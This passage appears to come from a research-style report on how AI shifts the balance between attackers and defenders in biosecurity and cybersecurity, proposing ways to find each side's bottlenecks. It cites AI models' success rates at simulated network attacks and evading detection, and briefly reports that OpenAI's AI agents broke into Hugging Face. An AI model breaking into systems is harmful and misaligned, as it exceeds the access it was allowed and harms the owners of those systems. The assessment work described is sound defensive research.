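AI has sped up the early work. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that designed 92 candidate nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against Covid variants in a few days instead of weeks or months. Several were promising in laboratory tests, and two of these bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. The agents could not run those tests, and they sometimes suggested impractical experiments because they lacked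 information about the laboratory's equipment.

There is less evidence that AI shortens trials in patients. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published results from a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, a lung drug it developed with AI. The company says it found the drug candidate in about 18 months, but patients still had to take it for 12 weeks, and larger trials have to follow. That year the European Medicines Agency also accepted an AI tool that helps specialists read liver biopsies in drug trials. More consistent readings could let a trial reach a clear answer with fewer patients, which would shorten recruitment but not the treatment itself.

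In an emergency, production is a limit as well as design and testing. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) calls for faster ways to check candidate treatments and for factories that can switch to emergency production within days.

### Which side gains

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have the advantage because developing a cure takes longer than creating a new threat, and a self-replicating pathogen keeps doing damage in the meantime. They compare this delay to slow patching in critical infrastructure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that a new virus might cost about $100,000 to develop, and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion.

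The cost comparison is weak evidence of who gains from AI, because it doesn't show which step holds either side back. The $100,000 figure also doesn't show how many people could do the work for that price.

Olvera's account suggests that attackers gain little for now, because laboratory work still holds them back. On the evidence from the trial, AI has sped up the work before the bottleneck on both sides. That bottleneck is reliable laboratory work for novices and testing in people for vaccine developers. If better advice makes novices more reliable, it will ease the bottleneck for would-be attackers, while vaccine developers will still have to wait for testing in people.

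The trial included only novices, and the results could be different for people who already have the skills. Bengio and colleagues report continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. According to METR, similar studies of expert teams would be considerably harder to run, partly because success in new research is difficult to define.

Defenders can avoid some of the delay by acting before an outbreak or by using measures that don't depend on a new vaccine. Bengio and colleagues list better detection of new diseases, drugs that work against many viruses, and less indoor transmission of pathogens. A drug approved in advance has already been through its trials, so once an outbreak starts it only has to be made and distributed. These measures also work against natural epidemics, so governments have reason to pay for them even if they think deliberate attacks are unlikely.

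Automated laboratories could change the comparison again. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers are exploring robotic laboratories that would run experiments and return the results to the AI. Olvera expects that robotics could also reduce the skill needed for misuse. Vaccine developers could test more candidates before trials in people, but the trials would still take months.

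## How can an assessor find out which constraint binds on each side?

An assessor, such as an AI company's safety team or a government institute, has to use prices, incident records, repair dates and experiments to infer what attackers and defenders are short of, because nobody publishes a list. AI companies already judge new models by rules that touch on attackers' bottlenecks but leave out defenders'.

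### The thresholds companies use

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits to extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI worries that removing attackers' bottlenecks could upset the balance between attack and defence.

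Both examples describe what the model can do, and neither requires anyone to find out what attackers lacked. Suppose a gang already breaks into more companies than it can negotiate with. A model that found and exploited flaws automatically would still rate "High", though it would not earn the gang another ransom. OpenAI's later post explaining the level mentioned only abilities, such as developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. In TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, the company says that threat modelling, the study of how attacks might unfold, identifies "where critical bottlenecks exist for different threat actors". Testing the model can't identify these bottlenecks, because they depend on the actors.

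*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that other companies have made different choices. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the additional harm a model could cause compared with a world without generative AI, so it is closer to uplift than to a score. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided and dropped the category in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic restricted access to the model even though it had no cyber threshold for the model to cross.

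None of the three companies' thresholds accounts for how much defenders gain. OpenAI promises to contribute to better defensive tools when a model rates "High", and has published a plan to give more defenders access to such tools. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a model its top rating for the first time in its Cyber series. OpenAI also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. To measure what defenders gained, an assessor would have to find out how many of those patches the maintainers accepted and how many servers now run them.

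Anterola and colleagues also leave out defenders' gains, but they acknowledge this and estimate its effect. They put the extra harm from public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year, a figure they call illustrative. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from those sources, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They think a parallel model of defenders' gains is necessary.

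OpenAI may still change its wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Four signs from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. A country may lack good schools, roads, courts and banks at once, and its government can't fix everything. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco recommended looking for the constraint whose relief would raise growth the most. They contrasted Brazil, which had profitable projects but very high interest rates, with El Salvador, where credit was cheap but investment was low because firms saw too few projects worth paying for. More savings would help Brazil but do little for El Salvador.

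*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008), a handbook by Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner, gives four signs of a binding constraint. An assessor could look for them in security data as follows.

| Sign | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Relief commands a high price | Prices of exploits, stolen access and skilled recruits | Spending on triage, patching or an hour of downtime |
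| Output moves when the constraint eases | Break-ins after someone publishes a working exploit | Repairs after an offer of free findings, staff or maintenance time |
| People try to get round it | A switch from exploits to stolen passwords | Firewall rules instead of patches, limits on incoming reports |
| Those who need it least do best | Growth of gangs that need no mules | Faster repair where software updates itself |

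An assessor can look at what each side would pay for one more unit of an input, such as a bug report or an exploit. The operators of cURL's reward programme and the Internet Bug Bounty closed them because of backlogs. They evidently no longer wanted to pay for more reports, which suggests that discovery was not their bottleneck. On the attacking side, the model OpenAI ran on Linux produced exploits for a small fraction of what Pwn2Own had paid, so exploits should be a much weaker constraint for attackers with a similar model. Many prices are hard to observe or interpret, however, because volunteers work unpaid, criminals trade in private, and the price of a stolen password includes the seller's risk of arrest.

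To see whether relieving a step raises output, an assessor needs an event that relieved only that step. The publication of a working exploit for a known flaw comes close, because attackers no longer have to build their own. If break-ins through that flaw jump within days, exploit-building was probably holding attackers back. If the number hardly changes, they were probably short of something else, such as worthwhile targets or staff. Publication may also prompt defenders to patch, so the assessor should compare the flaw with similar ones whose exploits stayed private. Project Glasswing was a similar event for defenders. It supplied findings to many open-source projects, which patched few of them, and to Mozilla, which patched hundreds.

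An assessor can look at people's workarounds to see what they are trying to save. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send vulnerability reports more slowly, and cURL stopped handling minor ones confidentially, which points to a shortage of time for triage and patching. Companies that block attacks at the firewall avoid having to install a patch in a hurry. Mozilla, by contrast, built a system around an AI model to find more flaws. Attackers' choices are harder to interpret. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as a way into systems, perhaps because exploits had become easier to build or because defenders were patching more slowly.

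The handbook illustrates the last sign with the Sahara, which has many camels and hardly any hippos. Camels need little water, so water is probably what limits animal life there. Laptops and routers both need someone to find and fix their flaws, but a laptop can usually update itself, while a router's owner may have to schedule an interruption to install the fix. In Qualys' data, the median repair took many times longer for flaws in Cisco's routers and switches than for flaws on laptops, which suggests that installation is the constraint on routers. For attackers, an assessor could compare extortion gangs, which victims pay directly, with bank thieves, who need money mules. If the gangs grow much faster, that suggests the thieves are limited by how much stolen money they can cash out.

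A single sign can mislead. Suppose a company pays high wages for security engineers, hires ten more and patches no faster. Other employers may have driven up the wages, and the company's own bottleneck may be its monthly maintenance window.

### What each step costs an attacker

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a four-stage method for finding the steps of an attack that AI could make much cheaper.

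1. They assembled a set of typical attacks. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of break-ins, and chose seven attack chains. These were phishing, malicious software, denial of service, interception of traffic, zero-day attacks and two common attacks on websites. One slips commands into a site's database, and the other plants harmful code in a page that visitors trust.
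2. For each chain, they looked for the stages that had cost attackers the most time, effort and knowledge.
3. They chose tests of those stages. They proposed to measure how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.
4. They proposed to combine the results into a score for how much the model cuts the cost of attacks.

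They compare this to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and an assessor would track the cost of a fixed set of attacks. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with 10 spent on reconnaissance, 50 on the exploit, 30 on avoiding detection and 10 on stealing data. If a model cuts the exploit work by 80% and the work of avoiding detection by half, the attack takes 45 hours and its cost falls by 55%.

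Saving time on each attack leads to more attacks only if the gang was short of hours. A gang with 400 hours a month could go from four attacks to almost nine, but it would earn more only if it could also negotiate more ransoms. An assessor therefore needs evidence of the gang's staffing and income alongside the cost score.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 tests. It succeeded in 40% of tests of staying undetected or hiding who was responsible, but in only 6.25% of tests of exploiting flaws. Testers should cover the whole chain, because looking only at exploitation would have missed the steps where the model could help most. The model is too old for its scores to apply to current ones.

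The 12,000 attempts show where attackers sought help from AI, which resembles the third sign, an effort to get round a constraint. But people also use AI where it works best, even if they aren't short of that skill. Google collected the records, and a main source is the use of its Gemini models by hacking groups it tracks, so attackers who used other models or no AI may be missing. Rodriguez and colleagues also favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. The set is therefore unsuitable for estimating how much AI helps attackers overall.

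They suggest measuring a defence by how much it raises the attacker's cost. They did not build a matching set of tasks for defenders, but CERT/CC's steps for handling a vulnerability, from discovery to deployment, would be a good basis for one. An assessor could time each step for a few typical repairs, such as a browser update and a change to a hospital server, and repeat the timing with each new model.

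### Estimating uplift step by step

A cost score does not show how many more attacks succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate this with a model of expected annual damage:

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 8%, the expected damage rises to $64 million. Because the estimate is the product of four factors, an assessor can see which of them account for the rise.

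Murray and colleagues built such a model for nine scenarios, from attacks by amateurs to disruption of infrastructure. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and used past cases and intelligence on attackers to estimate what each factor would be without AI. They then estimated how these figures would change if an AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

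For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

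The models available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting into a system, running code there and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files. It did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the chance of success at each step. This makes bottlenecks harder to identify, because a shortage of staff mainly affects the number of attempts. The language models' probability estimates were fairly close to the experts', but the increases they predicted in quantities were often much smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

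The structure of the model is still useful. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so making a step certain multiplies the total by 1/p, where p is the current chance of passing that step. An attacker who already gets past a step 90% of the time can increase the total by at most 11%, however good the AI, while one who gets past it 30% of the time could increase it by up to 233%. The assessor can therefore rank the steps by room for improvement, then test the AI on those with the most.

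Attackers often have more than one way to complete a step. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of getting into a network by phishing or through a flaw as

1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance through a flaw)

If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, independently of each other, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. A model that doubles the success rate of the exploit raises this only to 58%, because some of the additional victims would have fallen for the phishing anyway. An assessor who treated the flaw as the only way in would have predicted that the attacker's success rate doubles.

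### 0.084 or 0.60

Anterola and colleagues also show how much the product of estimates for each step can differ from a test of the whole attack. They multiplied the experts' estimates for each step of a ransomware attack on a small company, taken from the model by Murray and colleagues, and got a success rate of 0.084. In AISI's test of a whole attack on a simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview's success rate was 0.60.

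Much of the gap comes from comparing different things. The experts considered criminals who need a way into a real company, while AISI's model started with access and faced no active defenders. The two attacks also have different hard steps. AI helped the ransomware criminals most with getting in and running code, but the hardest parts of the simulated attack were moving between machines and getting data out. When Anterola and colleagues varied their figures for those two steps, the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12, so errors there can't explain the gap.

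Chance cannot explain the gap either. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% is three times the product.

Small errors in estimating each step also compound over a long chain. Ten steps that each succeed 78% of the time have an 8% chance of all succeeding, while ten that each succeed 95% of the time have a 60% chance. An expert can easily confuse 78% with 95% when estimating a step, and doing so at every step changes the overall estimate sevenfold.

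Another error comes from averaging over different attackers. Suppose half of all attackers get past each of ten steps 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The average is 77.5%, and raising it to the tenth power gives an overall success rate of 8%. The actual rate is 30%, because the skilled half accounts for almost all the successes. To avoid this error, experts have to estimate the success rate at each step only for attackers who have already got past the earlier ones.

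Anterola and colleagues call the 0.084 a placeholder and leave it out of their harm totals. An assessor who wants to use such a product should first check it against an attempt at the whole attack with the same kind of target, starting access and defences. If the two results differ greatly, the estimates for the individual steps aren't good enough to show which step is the bottleneck.

### Reading defenders' capacity from their records

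Defenders keep better records than criminals. Many organisations log the dates when problems are reported and fixed. Etcibasi and colleagues use these dates to estimate how many people were working on the problems and how many problems they could close per day.

An assessor first counts the open tickets over time, adding one for each report and subtracting one for each fix. The assessor then divides the history into periods in which the backlog behaved similarly, such as before and after the firm's staff began working from home. For each period, the assessor runs computer simulations of teams of different sizes and speeds, with each person handling one ticket at a time, and keeps the size and speed whose simulated backlog best matches the real one.

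The method was tested on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and on the security tickets of a large logistics company. Only the company had staffing records to check the results against.

| Period | People, recorded | People, inferred | Tickets closed per day, recorded | Tickets closed per day, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2019 | 119.7 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| Winter 2019–20 | 106.0 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
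| Spring 2020 to early 2025 | 103.5 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

Etcibasi and colleagues claim an accuracy of 91 to 96%. Five of the six estimates are within 10% of the record. The sixth, for the short period between two stable ones, is 39% too high, so the method is least reliable when conditions are changing quickly. The results are still good for a method that uses only dates.

The team's size hardly changed after 2019, but the number of tickets it closed per day fell by more than half. The team may have become slower, or it may have had less to do, since a team that keeps up can't close more tickets than arrive. Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, helps to distinguish the two. The average time a ticket stays open equals the number of open tickets divided by the number closed per day. The company had roughly 200 open tickets in 2019 and 100 later, which gives about 6 days in both cases.

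The workload had halved, but tickets took as long as before. If the team had been short of people in 2019, tickets should have moved faster once there were fewer of them. The unchanged delay suggests that procedure determined how long tickets took. Etcibasi and colleagues found that many took about seven days, which they connect with the company's targets. More staff would probably not have helped much. An assessor can learn a team's real capacity from its busiest weeks, when more tickets arrive than it can close.

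The data have other weaknesses. Etcibasi and colleagues removed tickets that were still open, so the data leave out problems nobody managed to fix. Many of the tickets are alerts or requests for help, such as a wave in 2019 from staff who needed recovery keys for their encrypted computers. The data also give only one interval from report to fix, which covers triage, patching and installation. Recording the date of each step separately would show where the backlog forms, and so which step is the constraint.

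The records also omit flaws that nobody has found. The invented company described earlier has 1,000 hidden flaws and finds and fixes 10 a month, so its tickets show no backlog. The team looks well staffed, and it may be, but discovery is the bottleneck, and the ticket system can't show how many flaws remain.

An assessor can estimate the total number of flaws in a piece of code by having two searchers examine it independently. If one finds A flaws, the other finds B, and both find C of the same flaws, the total is about A × B / C. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, in which they mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

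In Palo Alto Networks' test, one model found 235 flaws and another found 139, at most 46 of which the first had also found. If both searched the same code, the estimated total is at least 235 × 139 / 46, or about 710 flaws. The true number is probably higher, because both models are likely to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also excludes any flaw that neither model can recognise.

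### A proposed trial: one finished step for free

With the methods so far, an assessor infers bottlenecks from what people already do. An experiment could test for them directly. In the trial proposed here, whose figures are invented, the organisers would do one step of the work for each group, free of charge, and measure the final outcome.

The three invented groups with different monthly capacities show what the results would look like. In the table, a free step counts as having unlimited capacity.

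| Invented group | Output now | Free discovery | Free middle step | Free last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (find 2, build 4, intrude 20) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defender (find 50, triage 40, fix and deploy 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Software maker (find 25, fix 300) | 25 | 300 | none | 25 |

The bottleneck is the constraint whose column shows a gain, and the size of the gain shows how far output can rise before the next constraint binds. The defender's output stops at 40 because triage then limits it.

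Sometimes doing just one step for a side doesn't help, whichever step it is. Suppose an attacker could find only 2 flaws and build only 2 exploits. Doing either step for it would leave it at 2 intrusions, but doing both would let it make 20. The trial therefore needs at least one group that has two steps done for it.

For defenders, an assessor could recruit companies of similar size and randomly assign them to groups. One group would carry on as usual. Each of the others would receive one kind of help: checked reports of flaws in their systems, staff to triage reports, tested patches, or technicians and a paid-for maintenance window to install patches. After six months, independent testers would try to break into every company, using the same methods and the same amount of time, without knowing which help each had received. The main result would be the share of companies in each group that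 they got into.

Suppose the testers get into 60% of the companies that received no help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, the trial needs about 40 companies in each of the five groups, or 200 in total. To detect a fall to 45%, it needs about 170 in each, or 850 in total. Counting the machines the testers reach, and not just whether they get in, could reduce these numbers. The organisers should run a pilot first, because the biology trial by Hong and colleagues lost most of its statistical power when far fewer novices finished than its planners had expected.

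Trial organisers who know of a dangerous flaw can't leave a company open to attack for the sake of a control group. They could search only the systems of companies due to receive reports, then offer everyone the same search when the trial ends. They should, as far as possible, keep the two groups from sharing suppliers. If a supplier fixed a flaw found at one company and sent the patch to all its customers, the control group would become safer too, and the trial would understate the gain.

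An assessor could not ethically complete a step of an attack for real criminals, but could do so for professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack them with permission. The testers would work in teams on simulated networks with active defenders. Some teams would receive an undisclosed flaw, others a working exploit, a password for an ordinary account or administrator rights over the network. The assessor would then count how many networks each team stole a planted file from within a week.

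In AISI's simulation and the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants also had some steps done for them, but they all received the same help, so we can't tell from the results how much difference the help made.

A trial with penetration testers would measure only limits of skill and time, because testers don't worry about arrest or have to collect a ransom. To find out whether collecting ransoms limits a gang, an assessor would have to use police records, such as messages from a seized server that show how many victims the gang left waiting because it had nobody to negotiate with them.

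One more group on each side could receive the AI model. Making the step free shows the most any tool for that step could achieve, and the AI group shows how much of that the model delivers. If free discovery raised the software maker's output from 25 repairs to 300 and the model raised it to 250, the model would have delivered 225 of the possible 275 extra repairs, or 82%.

### A sample report

A single verdict on whether a model helps attackers or defenders would hide the differences between actors. The sample below covers a hypothetical model that finds flaws ten times as fast as specialists but does nothing else. Nobody has run the free-step trial, so the judgements are based on evidence up to November 2026.

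| Group | Step that probably holds it back | Confidence | Likely gain from faster discovery alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hacking groups | Skilled operators' time for each target | Low, since staffing is secret | Small |
| Organised criminals | Time for each victim, or cash-out for some gangs | Medium for time, low for cash-out | Small while published patches provide enough flaws to exploit |
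| Unskilled individuals | Skill at nearly every step | Medium | Very small |
| Software makers that fix their own code | Discovery until early 2026, engineers' time since then | Medium | Large as long as engineers are available |
| Volunteer maintainers | Time for triage and patching | High | None, or a loss if extra reports take time from patching |
| Organisations that install others' patches | Testing, maintenance windows and incomplete lists of machines | Medium | Very small |
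| Operators of pumps or hospital equipment | Downtime they can allow | Medium | Very small |

The report should name the exact model and say whether its safeguards were on, since a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. It should state the outcome for each group using a measure that fits the group, such as the number of victims who pay or machines that remain open. It should not add these outcomes together, because they have no common unit.

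An assessment needs a date for the next one, because bottlenecks can move within months. Mythos Preview appeared two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far better at building working exploits. An assessor who judged in February that building exploits was the attackers' bottleneck would have had to check again in April.

For this sample, 31 March 2027 would be a sensible date to repeat the assessment. By then the US federal patching deadlines and the shorter disclosure periods of Anthropic and Project Zero should all be in force, and they could change how quickly defenders fix flaws and install patches. The assessor should repeat it earlier if a new model completes an attack on a simulated network with active defenders, or if maintainers begin to patch flaws as fast as they acknowledge the reports.
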